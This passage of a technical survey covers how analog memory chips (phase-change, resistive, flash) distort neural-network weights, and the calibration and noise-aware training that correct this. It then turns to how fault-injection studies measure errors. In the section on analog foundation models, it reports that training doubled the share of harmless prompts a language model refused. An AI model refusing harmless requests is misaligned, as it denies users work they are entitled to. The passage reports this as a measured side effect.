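Joshi and colleagues measured an average exponent of about 0.06 and note that it is higher for the glassy state than for the crystalline one, so the exponent depends on the stored weight as well as on the individual cell. *State Independent Low Resistance Drift SiSbTe Phase Change Memory* (2024) describes a material that reduces this dependence, with an exponent of about 0.04 at 65 °C across the whole range of conductances.

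Resistive memory stores a weight in a thin conductive path through an oxide, and researchers often describe its drift statistically. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA+*, use a model from IBM's simulation software in which each cell's conductance shifts by a random amount. After t seconds, the shift in µS has

mean = 0.089 × log(t)

standard deviation = 0.042 × log(t) + 0.4118

The result is then multiplied by a random factor with a spread of 5% to represent differences between devices. If log is the natural logarithm, the average shift is about +1.0 µS after one day, with a spread of 0.9 µS. After ten years the shift is only +1.7 µS, with a spread of 1.2 µS, so much of the change happens early.

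The two models distort weights differently. With v = 0.05, phase-change cells at 1 µS and 10 µS both lose about a third of their conductance in a day. In the resistive model, cells with the same starting conductances both gain about 1 µS on average, which doubles the conductance of the 1 µS cell but raises that of the 10 µS cell by only 10%. If a weight is stored as the difference between two cells, the subtraction cancels most of this average shift. The random spread remains and affects small weights most, relative to their size.

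Drift also varies greatly between resistive materials. *High-accuracy inference using HfOxSy/HfS2 Memristors* (2025) reports less than 3% drift in HfOxSy/HfS2 cells, compared with up to 30% over the same period in a model based on thousands of hafnium oxide cells. The paper treats the larger figure as the worst case and describes it as statistically stronger.

Flash memory stores a weight as trapped electrical charge, which can leak away. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues measured this loss on a fabricated flash array and used the data to simulate networks 60 days after programming (*Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, 2026). Even with corrections, accuracy was 2–4% below its starting level.

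### Why shared errors do more harm

Take a column with 256 products, each of size 1, and suppose that every weight has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The variances of independent errors add up, so the variance of the total error is

256 × 0.05² = 0.64

and its standard deviation is 0.8. If all the products are positive, the correct sum is 256, and the error is only 0.3% of it. If the signs are mixed at random, the products mostly cancel and a typical sum is about 16. The same error is then 5% of the sum. Independent errors therefore average out fully only when the products reinforce one another.

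If every weight is instead 5% too small, every sum is also 5% too small, regardless of the signs or the number of cells in the column.

A shared offset can be worse. If the inputs are all 1 and every weight is too high by 0.05, the errors all have the same sign and add up to 256 × 0.05 = 12.8, which is 80% of a typical sum when the signs are mixed. This can happen in designs that store each weight relative to a common reference conductance instead of using pairs of conductances. If the cells shift and the reference doesn't, the same error enters every column.

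Karfakis and Gupta simulated this case for ViT-B/16, an image classifier with a normal accuracy of about 84.5%. Five days after the resistive memory was programmed, the model's accuracy was 24.8% when the reference cells aged along with the weights, and 0.1% when the chip subtracted a fixed reference.

### What real chips have measured

In an early demonstration of how drift affects a network, Joshi and colleagues stored an image classifier's 361,722 weights on a phase-change chip, using two cells per weight. They read the conductances at intervals over one day and ran the rest of the network in software. The network sorted small images into ten classes with 93.75% accuracy after 25 seconds. Without drift correction, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, within about 1,000 seconds.

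With an exponent of 0.06, the average conductance falls by only about 20% between 25 and 1,000 seconds. The researchers had trained the network to tolerate random weight noise of 3.8%, but this did not protect it from a decline that all the weights shared. Rescaling each layer's output by a single factor kept accuracy above 92.6% for the whole day, so the shared part of the drift must have caused most of the collapse.

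*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM chip that does much more of the work itself. It has 64 crossbars of 256 × 256 weights, and digital circuits for the steps between multiplications. The team sent 2,048 random inputs to each crossbar and calculated which weights would best fit the outputs. The difference between these weights and the intended ones measures programming error and drift. The output error that remains after this fit comes from read noise, wires and converters.

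Wrong weights caused nearly all the error when one cell stored the size of each weight. Using up to two cells reduced the weight error, and the other errors became noticeable. In this two-cell setup, the chip was about as precise as a digital one with 3-bit to 4-bit weights. An image classifier trained to tolerate noise scored 92.81% on the chip and 93.67% in software. The multiplication error still grew with time because each weight drifted at a slightly different rate.

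A language model has also run on a phase-change chip. *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model* (2025) used 28.3 million cells to store 7.1 million weights, which the model reuses in all 12 layers. Its average score on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the software version, and uncorrected drift lowered it by roughly another 5% over 30 days.

The newest results come from a flash chip by IBM and Micron. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, joined a logic chip to a memory chip with many stacked layers of cells and programmed the cells to 16 levels. They compare its typical multiplication error, measured relative to the largest output, with figures for earlier chips:

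| Memory | Multiplication error | Task | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change, IBM, 2023 | 7.4% | Speech recognition | 0.9% |
| Phase-change, IBM, 64 cores | 2.7% | Images, 10 classes | 0.86% |
| Resistive, 2025 | About 7% | Handwritten digits | 1.6% |
| Flash, IBM and Micron, 2026 | 4.1% | Images, 10 classes | 0.43% |
| The same flash chip | 4.1% | Images, 100 classes | 3.23% |

The multiplication error is a poor guide to lost accuracy. The same flash chip lost over seven times as much accuracy with 100 classes as with 10. The error figures are also only roughly comparable, because they depend on the inputs and weights in each test. The 2023 chip lost little accuracy even though the speech model had 45 million weights and, according to *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, had no extra training for analog hardware.

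### What simulations predict for larger networks

Few analog chips can hold a large modern model, so most evidence on such models comes from simulation. Dong and colleagues simulated uncorrected drift in resistive memory:

| Network and task | No drift | 1 hour | 1 day | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 10 image classes | 92.2% | 90.4% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| ResNet-20, 100 image classes | 68.8% | 48.9% | 35.2% | 9.1% |
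| ResNet-50, 1,000 image classes | 76.1% | 33.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| BERT-base, recognising paraphrases | 90.1% | 89.9% | 89.6% | 88.8% |

Accuracy fell more on harder image tasks, as it did on the flash chip. BERT, a language model, lost very little. One likely reason is that its normalisation recalculates the scale of the activations for every input, while image networks like ResNet use averages stored during training, which no longer match the activations once the chip drifts. BERT's paraphrase task also has only two possible answers, so small errors seldom change the result.

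These predictions depend heavily on the simulation's set-up. Karfakis and Gupta also simulated ResNet-50 after one day on resistive memory and got an accuracy of 58.1%, compared with 0.7% for Dong and colleagues. They ran the first and last layers digitally and gave each column its own scale, whereas Dong and colleagues rounded the network's weights and activations to 4 bits.

Karfakis and Gupta found much larger losses when they used cheaper hardware settings (6-bit ADCs and one scale per crossbar) and again waited one day. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 37.4%. The accuracy of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, fell from 74.4% to 27.0% on four multiple-choice tests, which is close to guessing.

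A further experiment separated cell errors from converter errors. Phi-3-mini, a smaller language model, scored 82.3% without analog errors, 77.9% with cell errors, and 75.6% with both cell errors and 8-bit converters. In that set-up, cell errors lowered the score about twice as much as the converters did. The experiment's settings came from *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), which likewise concludes that unmodified language models perform worse on analog hardware than 4-bit models do on digital hardware.

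### How errors build up across layers and tokens

Each layer receives the errors of the previous one and adds its own. Suppose that each of 32 layers adds an independent error of 2% and passes on earlier errors at the same relative size. The variances add, so the final error is about 2% × √32, or 11%. If each layer instead shrinks its output by 2%, the final signal is 0.98³², or 52%, of its correct size. Real networks don't follow this calculation exactly, because residual connections carry part of the signal around each layer and normalisation can restore its scale. But the calculation helps explain why a modest shared decline was so damaging to the 32-layer network that Joshi and colleagues tested.

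Rahman and Qian found in *Attention Under Attack* that analog noise did the most harm in the layers that produce the queries, keys and values for attention. Errors there can make the model draw information from the wrong parts of the text.

A small numerical error can also make a language model produce a wrong word, which then affects the words that follow. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time and never revise it. A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and fills it in over several rounds, beginning with the tokens it predicts with the most confidence and leaving uncertain ones until it has more context.

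Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, compared how the two types handle analog errors. In their simulations, they multiplied each weight in the main layers by a random factor and kept the same factors for every token and every round. This represents one chip with fixed programming errors, and leaves out read noise and further drift. They then ran hybrid tests on a cluster of 16 flash chips, with the main matrix multiplications on the chips and everything else on digital hardware. These are the results on school mathematics problems, with weight errors of about 15%:

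| Model | Digital accuracy | Accuracy with analog chips | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, autoregressive | 74.8% | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| LLaDA 8B, diffusion, 64 rounds | 38.1% | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| LLaDA 8B, diffusion, 256 rounds | 70.2% | 62.8% | 10.5% |
| LLaDA 8B, diffusion, 512 rounds | 74.1% | 71.2% | 3.9% |

The diffusion model's advantage depends on the number of rounds. It lost more than Llama-3 with 64 rounds and much less with 512, but with 512 each answer took 5.58 seconds instead of 0.73 and used nearly eight times as much energy.

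The extra rounds can't average out the weight errors when those errors are fixed, and Feng and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they drew new errors for each round. They then forced small diffusion models to settle a chosen token either at the start or eight rounds later. Waiting reduced the share of mismatches afterwards from 83.5% to 26.5% in one model and from 85% to 30% in another. This supports their explanation that early decisions let errors spread, though they acknowledge there may be other causes.

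The comparison between Llama-3 and LLaDA is less controlled, because the models were trained on different data and received different numbers of worked examples in their prompts. Feng and colleagues compared matched pairs of small models in the hybrid tests. With 125 million weights, analog errors increased the autoregressive model's loss by 0.75% and the diffusion model's by 0.19%. With 45 million weights, the increases were 1.14% and 0.84%, a much smaller difference.

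## How do calibration and noise-aware training keep analog inference accurate?

Calibration corrects errors that many cells of an analog chip share, such as the average loss of conductance over time, but not the random error in each cell. Engineers therefore also train the network to tolerate noise, or rearrange its calculations so that the noise does less harm. In simulations, the best results for language models are within about 2 to 5 percentage points of the accuracy of digital inference.

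### Corrections that leave the model unchanged

Correction begins while the chip writes the weights. The chip checks each cell repeatedly, which removes most of the differences between cells. Designers can reduce the remaining programming error by storing each weight in several pairs of cells. Using four pairs that contribute equally, instead of one, halves the error relative to the weight if the errors are independent, but the crossbar needs more area and energy.

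After programming, the chip can measure how each column responds and correct its output with a scale and an offset:

corrected output = scale × reading + offset

Suppose two test inputs should give outputs of 0 and 100, but the column reads 3 and 91. The scale is then 100 ÷ (91 − 3), or 1.136, and the offset is −3.4. Multiplying a later reading of 47 by the scale and adding the offset gives 50. Digital circuits can apply this correction after the converter. Giving every column its own converter range is harder, because the extra circuitry can take as much area as the converter, according to Karfakis and Gupta.

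Drift makes these settings out of date. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, describe a correction called global drift compensation:

1. Immediately after programming, the chip multiplies a set of known test inputs by the stored weights. It adds up the sizes of all the outputs, ignoring their signs, and saves the total.
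2. Just before inference at a later time, it applies the same inputs and calculates a new total.
3. It divides the saved total by the new one and multiplies all later outputs by this ratio.

Phase-change cells with a drift exponent v of 0.05 keep 66% of their conductance after one day. If the first total was 1,000, the new total is about 658, and the chip multiplies its outputs by 1.52. This restores the average weight, but it leaves the weight in a cell with v = 0.04 about 9% too high and the weight in a cell with v = 0.06 about 8% too low.

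Some of the remaining error is systematic because smaller weights drift faster. In the drift model that Rasch and colleagues use, the average drift exponent is 0.049 for cells at maximum conductance and 0.060 for cells at a tenth of it. A correction factor that is right for the largest weights therefore leaves weights at a tenth of their size about 9% too small after a day.

Rescaling restores the signal to its original size but also amplifies read noise, because this noise enters after the conductance has fallen. In the same model, a cell at maximum conductance has read noise of about 4.5% of its programmed value after one day. Multiplying the output by the drift correction raises this to almost 7%.

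Engineers can also correct image classifiers such as ResNet by running sample images through the chip and updating the averages and spreads stored in the batch normalisation layers, which drift has made out of date. Joshi and colleagues introduced this method for analog chips and called it AdaBS. Dong and colleagues point out that it requires keeping about 5% of the training images, or 7.5 megabytes for a small classifier. It also prevents engineers from merging the normalisation into the weights to reduce computation. The method doesn't apply to most language models, because they have no stored averages to update.

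### Training with analog noise

Noise-aware training works like training with bit flips, except that it adds a small random error to every weight. Büchel and colleagues use this rule:

noisy weight = weight + γ × (largest weight in the column) × ξ

Here ξ is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and γ is between 0.02 and 0.03. If the largest weight is 0.5 and γ is 0.02, the typical error is 0.01 for every weight in the column. This error is 2% of the largest weight but 20% of a weight of 0.05.

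Each training step imitates the path through the chip:

1. The software rounds the layer's inputs to 8 bits within a fixed range, as a digital-to-analog converter would.
2. It adds noise to the weights, multiplies, and rounds the outputs to 8 bits.
3. It compares the network's answer with the desired one and calculates the gradients using the noise-free weights.
4. It updates the noise-free weights and clips any that are too far from zero for their column.

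The clipping matters because the largest weight is mapped to the maximum conductance and the others are scaled in proportion. Suppose the maximum conductance is 25 µS, the largest weight is 0.5 and a typical weight is 0.05. The typical weight then gets 2.5 µS, and Rasch and colleagues' noise model gives a programming error of about 0.45 µS, or 18% of the weight. If training limits the weights to 0.15, the typical weight gets 8.3 µS. The error rises to 0.79 µS but falls to 9.5% of the weight.

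Büchel and colleagues found that clipping protected language models more than the added noise did, and that combining the two worked best. Clipping also provided most of the robustness in Stutz and colleagues' training for bit errors, but on an analog chip it also makes each stored weight more precise.

The input range also has to be a compromise, because widening it makes the converter's steps coarser and narrowing it cuts off more activations. Büchel and colleagues start with a range 15 to 18 times the standard deviation of the inputs, because cutting off values early in training prevented the model from learning well. They then adjust the range during training, favouring narrower ones. The range stays fixed during inference because recalculating it for each token would need expensive circuitry.

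### The 2023 reference point

Rasch and colleagues simulated 11 networks, with 0.3 million to 108 million weights, on phase-change crossbars with drift, programming error, read noise, voltage loss and converter limits. They scaled accuracy so that 0% meant guessing and 100% matched the original network. Five of the retrained networks scored above 99% one hour after programming, and two still did after a simulated year. The five were an image classifier, the language model BERT and three recurrent networks for speech or text.

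The larger image classifiers were more difficult:

| Network | Original accuracy | Not retrained, 1 hour | Not retrained, 1 year | Retrained, 1 hour | Retrained, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, 10 classes | 94.2% | 88.3% | 84.8% | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 classes | 76.1% | 67.5% | 61.8% | 75.2% | 72.8% |
| DenseNet-121, 1,000 classes | 74.4% | 52.6% | 40.2% | 71.8% | 63.9% |

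Rasch and colleagues had adjusted the scales and normalisation statistics to the simulated hardware even in the networks they did not retrain, so the gains from retraining come from changing the weights.

A few layers caused much of the remaining accuracy loss in ResNet-50. Removing phase-change noise from layers that hold 2% of its weights would bring it above the 99% mark, whereas DenseNet-121 would need the noise removed from layers that hold more than half of its weights. A chip could therefore run the sensitive layers on more accurate hardware. *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference* (2026) extends this idea with a method that chooses between an efficient but noisy path and an accurate 16-bit path during inference, without retraining the model.

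### Analog foundation models

Büchel and colleagues extended noise-aware training to two language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. They didn't have the original training data, so they had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text. A noisy copy of each model then learned to match the original's predictions on that text, a method called distillation. The researchers call the resulting models analog foundation models.

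The tests were simulations with programming noise based on measurements from IBM's 64-core phase-change chip. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, medicine, mathematics and logical inference:

| Model version | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no noise | 70.0% | 45.5% |
| Original, with noise | 62.0% | 35.7% |
| Analog foundation model, no noise | 68.4% | 43.2% |
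| Analog foundation model, with noise | 66.2% | 40.9% |
| Trained for 4-bit digital weights, no noise | 65.7% | 40.2% |
| Trained for 4-bit digital weights, with noise | 60.6% | 37.9% |

With noise, the analog models scored 3.8 and 4.6 points below the noise-free originals. For Phi-3-mini, 1.6 points of this gap came from the retraining and the 8-bit converters, not from random noise. The originals tested with noise ran without converter rounding, so the table somewhat understates the benefit of the training.

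Losses were larger in mathematics than on average. Noise lowered the original Phi-3-mini's score on school math problems from 79.9% to 58.5%, and training raised it to 71.4%. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 45.8% to 22.6%, and training raised it only to 30.8%, recovering about a third of the loss.

Training also made the results more consistent. Büchel and colleagues repeated each test with ten random sets of programming errors, which is like programming the model onto the chip ten times. The standard deviation of the mathematics score was 8.1 points for the original Phi-3-mini and 1.0 for the analog version. Without the training, the model could do much better at these problems on one chip than on another.

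Two further tests measured whether the models still followed instructions and refused harmful requests. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82.0% of harmful prompts without noise and 73.3% with it, while the analog version refused 80.7% with noise. But even without noise, training raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama-3.2-1B refused from 8.0% to 16.4%. An operator would need to repeat the model's safety tests after this kind of training.

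Noise-aware training of Phi-3-mini took about 22,000 GPU-hours (230 hours on 96 older NVIDIA V100 GPUs). It used less than 1% as many tokens as the original training, but it is still a lot of computation for each new model.

### Training less of the network

Newer methods differ in how much they train. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027), in *ABNAT*, a paper for a 2027 conference, retrain the model itself. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, train a small set of added weights. Dong and colleagues' method, VeRA+, trains only a few short lists of numbers, and Karfakis and Gupta train nothing. The scores below all come from simulations, and the tests are too different to rank the methods:

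| Method | Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Small image classifier, 20% noise | 58.9% with ordinary noise-aware training | 70.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, short factual answers | 24.5 with the same training but unadjusted inputs | 43.6 |
| Dong and colleagues | ResNet-50 after 10 years | 0.1% without correction | 70.3% |
| Karfakis and Gupta | Phi-3-mini, four multiple-choice tests | 72.9% unmodified; 79.7% as an analog foundation model | 78.4% |

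Li and colleagues report F1 scores, which measure on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

Yao and colleagues noticed that a network trained with noise can give the right answer while its attention is on the wrong parts of an image. They added a term to the training loss that penalises differences in attention between a noisy copy of the network and a clean one. This reduced the difference by 86% compared with ordinary noise-aware training. The method adds no work during inference but slowed training by 83%. Applying the extra term only to the last four blocks halved the slowdown and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

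The benefit depends on the noise level. With 5% noise, the classifier scored 87.6% with this method and 86.3% without noise training. With 20% noise, the classifier without noise training scored only 2.1%. Language models still performed poorly at 20% noise. Perplexity for the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model fell from 2,330 to 941, which is still about as uncertain as choosing at random among 941 tokens. Yao and colleagues trained the model on only about 262,000 tokens, repeated five times, so a longer run might do better.

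Li and colleagues build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a layer's weights W fixed and adds a small correction:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

The matrix A reduces the input to a few numbers, and B expands them again. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, reducing the input to eight numbers means training 32,768 weights instead of 4.2 million. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), digital processors calculate this correction. It raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a reasoning task from 38.0% to 70.7%. The gap between the analog and digital versions shrank by only about 15 points, from nearly 30, so the digital version must have improved too, and roughly half of the analog version's gain came from learning the task rather than overcoming noise.

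Li and colleagues also put the added weights on the analog chip, which makes them harder to train because a cell with 100 conductance levels can't store very small changes. In their Llama-3.2-1B test, the smallest step was 0.02, so a chip that rounded each update of 0.003 towards zero would never change the weight. Their method adds up these updates in digital memory. After seven updates, the total is 0.021, so the weight changes by one step and the remaining 0.001 carries over. Without this memory, the Llama-3-8B score fell from 43.6 to 28.7.

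The method also shrinks unusually large inputs and enlarges the matching weights to compensate, so the converter can use finer steps. For the added weights, it sends the eight most extreme input channels through a path that the simulation treats as free of converter errors, which a real chip would need to provide. With perfect converters everywhere, the model scored 47.8. Li and colleagues don't report how a model trained fully digitally scores on these questions, so the total loss from analog hardware is unclear.

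VeRA+ goes further and keeps A and B fixed as well. All layers share the same random matrices, and the method trains two short lists of scaling factors per layer, one applied after A and one after B. It prepares a separate set for each stage of drift:

1. The software simulates the drift at a given time on 100 versions of the chip.
2. If the average accuracy minus three standard deviations falls below a chosen limit, it trains a new set of factors for that time.
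3. It multiplies the time by 1.5 and repeats the test, up to ten years.
4. In service, the chip loads the right set according to its age.

With 11 sets, the method kept the accuracy loss of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, within 2.5%, and with five sets it kept the loss within 5%. Using 11 sets increased energy use by 4.5% and took about 5 kilobytes of storage, over 1,000 times less than storing the images for AdaBS. Both methods brought accuracy close to its original level.

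Every chip uses the same factors, so the factors can't correct random errors in individual cells. Their success suggests that much of the simulated damage was common to all chips. Dong and colleagues also tested real resistive cells. They programmed ResNet-20 onto five arrays, read the conductances a week later and calculated the network's accuracy in software. VeRA+ restored the accuracy to near its original level. This confirms that the method can compensate for one week of real drift, but the multiplications were digital and the ten-year results are still simulations.

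Karfakis and Gupta change how the chip represents a calculation, without changing its exact result. They first subtract the average input, which they know in advance, and add its contribution back digitally. The analog circuits then process only the part that varies. Next, they mix the numbers with a fixed matrix so that no single value is much larger than the rest. For example, this matrix mixes four outputs:

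½ × [[1, 1, 1, −1], [1, 1, −1, 1], [1, −1, 1, 1], [−1, 1, 1, 1]]

The mixing matrix turns the outputs (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, −4). The converter then only has to cover values up to 4 instead of 8, so its steps can be half as large. Applying the same matrix again, this time digitally, restores the original outputs. The chip stores weights with the mixing already applied, and the mixing also reduces the largest weights.

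Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, so if all four outputs have the same error, mixing leaves it unchanged. A more common version, which has a row of four positive entries, would double that error and put it all in one output.

On resistive memory with 6-bit converters, this method raised Phi-4's accuracy from 27.0% to 72.2%, about 2 points below its digital score, and added less than 1% to the number of operations. Small language models benefited less. Llama-3.2-1B scored 42.8%, while the analog foundation model scored 45.5% in the same set-up. Noise-aware training therefore still has an advantage for small models, but for larger ones the two approaches are close enough that avoiding the extra training may matter more.

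### When recalibration is practical

Global drift compensation is easy to repeat because it needs only a few test multiplications and no labelled data. Because drift follows a power law, corrections can also become less frequent as the chip ages. With v = 0.05, the average conductance falls by another 1% each time the chip's age increases by about 22%. To stay within 1%, a chip corrected after one day would need another correction about five hours later, but one corrected after 100 days could wait another 22 days. This schedule requires about 30 corrections between the first day and the end of the first year.

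Rasch and colleagues note that the chip could also correct each column separately, if it can measure the outputs precisely enough. A single column gives fewer outputs to average than a whole layer, so noise affects its correction factor more.

AdaBS takes more effort, and accuracy can fall sharply when its statistics are out of date. Karfakis and Gupta calibrated a ResNet-50 with AdaBS one second after programming and tested it five days later. Its accuracy was 7.2% on simulated phase-change memory and 42.7% on resistive memory. Even with fresh statistics, AdaBS scored 5.2 and 13.5 points below their own method, respectively. Their method lost at most 1.7 points on image classifiers over the same five days without reprogramming, but it still needs initial calibration of the converter ranges and, on phase-change memory, a new drift factor before use.

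VeRA+ relies on a timer instead of measurements in service, which is convenient if the chip ages as the model predicts. A measured drift factor has the advantage of reflecting the actual change in the outputs, whatever caused it.

Rewriting the weights resets drift, but writing resistive memory is slow and the cells tolerate a limited number of writes. Training a separate network for each chip could correct that chip's errors, but Rasch and colleagues consider this too slow and expensive for wide use. They recommend training once for a whole family of chips, then calibrating each chip only lightly.

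### When real noise differs from training noise

Training once for many chips works only if the network tolerates noise that differs from the noise simulated in training. The main test of the analog foundation models provides some evidence that networks can do this. During training, every weight in a column received noise of the same average size, whereas the phase-change noise in the test depended on each cell's conductance. The analog version of Phi-3-mini also kept its lead over the version trained for 4-bit digital weights when Büchel and colleagues changed the test noise. It scored 20.6 points higher with doubled phase-change noise and 7.1 points higher with noise based on resistive memory.

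Training for digital rounding prepares a model less reliably for analog noise, because rounding always changes a given weight in the same way and the model can adapt to that particular error. The most extreme example is Phi-3-mini after compression with SpinQuant, which rounds a model's weights without retraining them. With fixed input ranges, the compressed model's average score fell from 63.3% to 28.7% when Büchel and colleagues added analog noise, far below the uncompressed model's 62.0%.

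Training with too much noise can also reduce accuracy when the actual noise is low. The small classifier that Yao and colleagues trained with 20% noise scored 79.3% when run without noise, while the original network scored 86.3% even with 5% noise. Ordinary noise-aware training did worse, at 69.6%. Dong and colleagues describe the same problem with drift over time. A network trained for years of drift performs poorly in the first hours, and one trained for the first hours fails later. Rasch and colleagues had more success with a single training run, partly because global compensation removed the average drift before it reached the network.

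Errors of the same size can reduce accuracy by different amounts. Rasch and colleagues increased one kind of error at a time until the typical multiplication error rose from 15% to 20%. Noise in the inputs or outputs then reduced accuracy much more than errors in the weights did. The main tests of the analog foundation models included programming noise and 8-bit converters but no random output noise, so a chip with noisy output circuits could be less accurate than those test results suggest.

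The safety margin also varies between networks. ResNet-18 lost another 1% of its accuracy when phase-change noise was only 1.2 times the expected level, while a recurrent text model tolerated three times that level. Networks were particularly sensitive to cells stuck at a high or random conductance. Some large image classifiers became noticeably less accurate when 0.02% of cells were stuck this way. Programming failed on 0.9% of the nonzero cells in Joshi and colleagues' chip, although that chip ran a much smaller network. Designs with several pairs of cells per weight could tolerate more of these failures.

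## How is the effect of faults and mitigations measured, and can the figures be compared?

Readers can rarely compare figures from different studies directly. The measured effect of a fault depends on where researchers inject it, how many faults they inject, what they count as a wrong result and which test they use. The software that runs a model can also change its answers, even when the hardware has no faults.

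### Where the error goes in

Fault injection is more realistic at lower levels of the system, but slower. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, sort many of the existing tools by level. These are the main groups:

| Level | What the tool alters | Examples | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Gates or registers in a simulated chip design | HDFIT, SiFI-AI | Whole large models, which take too long to simulate |
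| Microarchitecture | Bits in simulated caches and register files | gpuFI-4 | Most of the arithmetic and control logic |
| Instruction | Results of instructions on a real GPU | SASSIFI, NVBitFI | Schedulers, buffers and other circuits that programs can't reach |
| Model | Weights and activations | PyTorchFI, TensorFI, Ares | Address errors, crashes and the way the chip divides up the work |

Tests that simulate the hardware in more detail take much longer. *GPU Reliability Assessment* (Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,258 machine-days for tests at the microarchitecture level and 10 for similar tests at the instruction level. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a full set of circuit-level tests on one matrix multiplication would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

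ENFOR-SA avoids most of this work by running the network in ordinary software and sending only the block of multiplications that contains the fault to a simulated grid of multipliers. The software then uses the result to finish the calculation. This took 6% longer on average than injecting the error in software alone.

Tonetto and colleagues used both methods to inject nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers with 8-bit weights. Faults injected in software changed the top-ranked class in 2.98% of cases, compared with 0.55% for faults injected in the simulated circuits. Many circuit faults never affect the grid's output, for example when a wrong weight is multiplied by an activation of zero.

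The injection level also changed which network looked most vulnerable. The small vision transformer DeiT-T failed almost four times as often as MobileNetV2 with software injection (9.95% against 2.67%), but slightly less often with circuit injection (0.91% against 1.00%).

Yang and colleagues found the same problem in 11 general GPU programs. Instruction-level and microarchitecture-level tests disagreed about which program was more vulnerable in 23 of the 55 possible pairs, or 42%. Random rankings would disagree on about half. For one program, the silent error rate was 74% in the instruction-level tests but extremely low in the microarchitecture-level tests. An engineer who relied on the instruction-level result might protect the wrong program.

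Tests can also overstate how well a mitigation works. Yang and colleagues ran each calculation three times and took a majority vote. This appeared to remove all silent errors in the instruction-level tests, but some remained in the microarchitecture tests. Crashes also increased in the microarchitecture tests, often by enough that the protected program failed more overall than the unprotected one. However, these tests assumed a GPU without error-correcting codes and injected faults only into its memories and caches, so they are a poor guide to arithmetic errors in a GPU that has such codes.

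The form of the error matters as much as its location. Most language-model studies flip one or two random bits in a single number. When Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in GPU circuits, 51% of the corrupted outputs were zeros, 48% were other valid numbers, and only 1% were infinities or "not a number". Among the valid numbers, the exponent bits were the least likely to be wrong.

Random bit flips therefore probably overstate how often such faults produce enormous values, so tests that use them would overrate a protection that only removes enormous values. The share of zeros that Tung and colleagues measured may be too high, because they filled the output memory with zeros before each test. Any result that the faulty GPU failed to write counted as a zero, but on a deployed server the same fault might leave an old value there.

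According to *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), Ahmadilivani and colleagues reviewed 139 papers and found that most studies concentrate on silent errors, while crashes, hangs and control circuits remain understudied.

### Checking injection against a particle beam

A particle beam hits the whole chip, including circuits that no injection tool can reach, so it is a useful check on injection. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods for 15 programs on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs. They first used the beam to measure the error rates of individual operations and memories. They then used injection to estimate how often each error would affect a program, and combined these estimates with the measured rates to predict the program's error rate in the beam.

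For silent errors, most predictions were within a factor of five of the measured rate, and 25 of 38 were too low. The paper's average differences are harder to interpret because they count underestimates as positive and overestimates as negative, so one prediction that is 10 times too low and another that is 10 times too high would average to zero. Some individual errors were large, including a prediction for one 16-bit program that was 27 times too high.

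The predictions for crashes were far worse, with measured rates on average 60 to 46,700 times higher than predicted, depending on the GPU and whether error correction was on. Most crashes probably began in circuits that the injection tools could not reach, such as the scheduler. Instruction-level tests can therefore give a rough silent error rate but no usable estimate of how often particles will crash a GPU.

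Two injection tools can also give different figures for the same program. On the same older GPU, NVBitFI's vulnerability figures were 18% higher on average than SASSIFI's, and 2.6 times as high for one program. The tools work with different versions of NVIDIA's compiler, which turn the same source code into different instructions.

The 2022 study by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues examined how serious the errors were in YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images. It called an error critical if it changed the detected objects. The study tried four kinds of fault: a single bit flip, a random value in one register, and random values or zeros across a group of 32 parallel threads. The mixture of faults produced critical errors 3.5 times as often as single flips in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.7 times as often in 32-bit arithmetic. Its share of critical errors was close to the share measured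 with the beam.

Two choices in the injection tests weaken that agreement as evidence. The team used images that had already produced critical errors in the beam tests, and errors may be unusually easy to cause on those images. The team also ran about the same number of trials for each kind of fault, although particles may not cause each kind equally often.

Software injection overstated the damage in Tonetto and colleagues' study but understated it in the YOLOv3 tests, because the two comparisons start from different events. Tonetto and colleagues counted every circuit fault, including the many that disappear inside the chip, while the YOLOv3 tests started after an error had reached a register that the program uses. A circuit fault may be unlikely to reach the program, but if it does, it can do more damage than a single bit flip.

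Engineers can get more reliable estimates by using the beam and injection for different parts of the problem. Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, calculate

silent error rate = s × (f₁·r₁·p₁ + f₂·r₂·p₂ + …)

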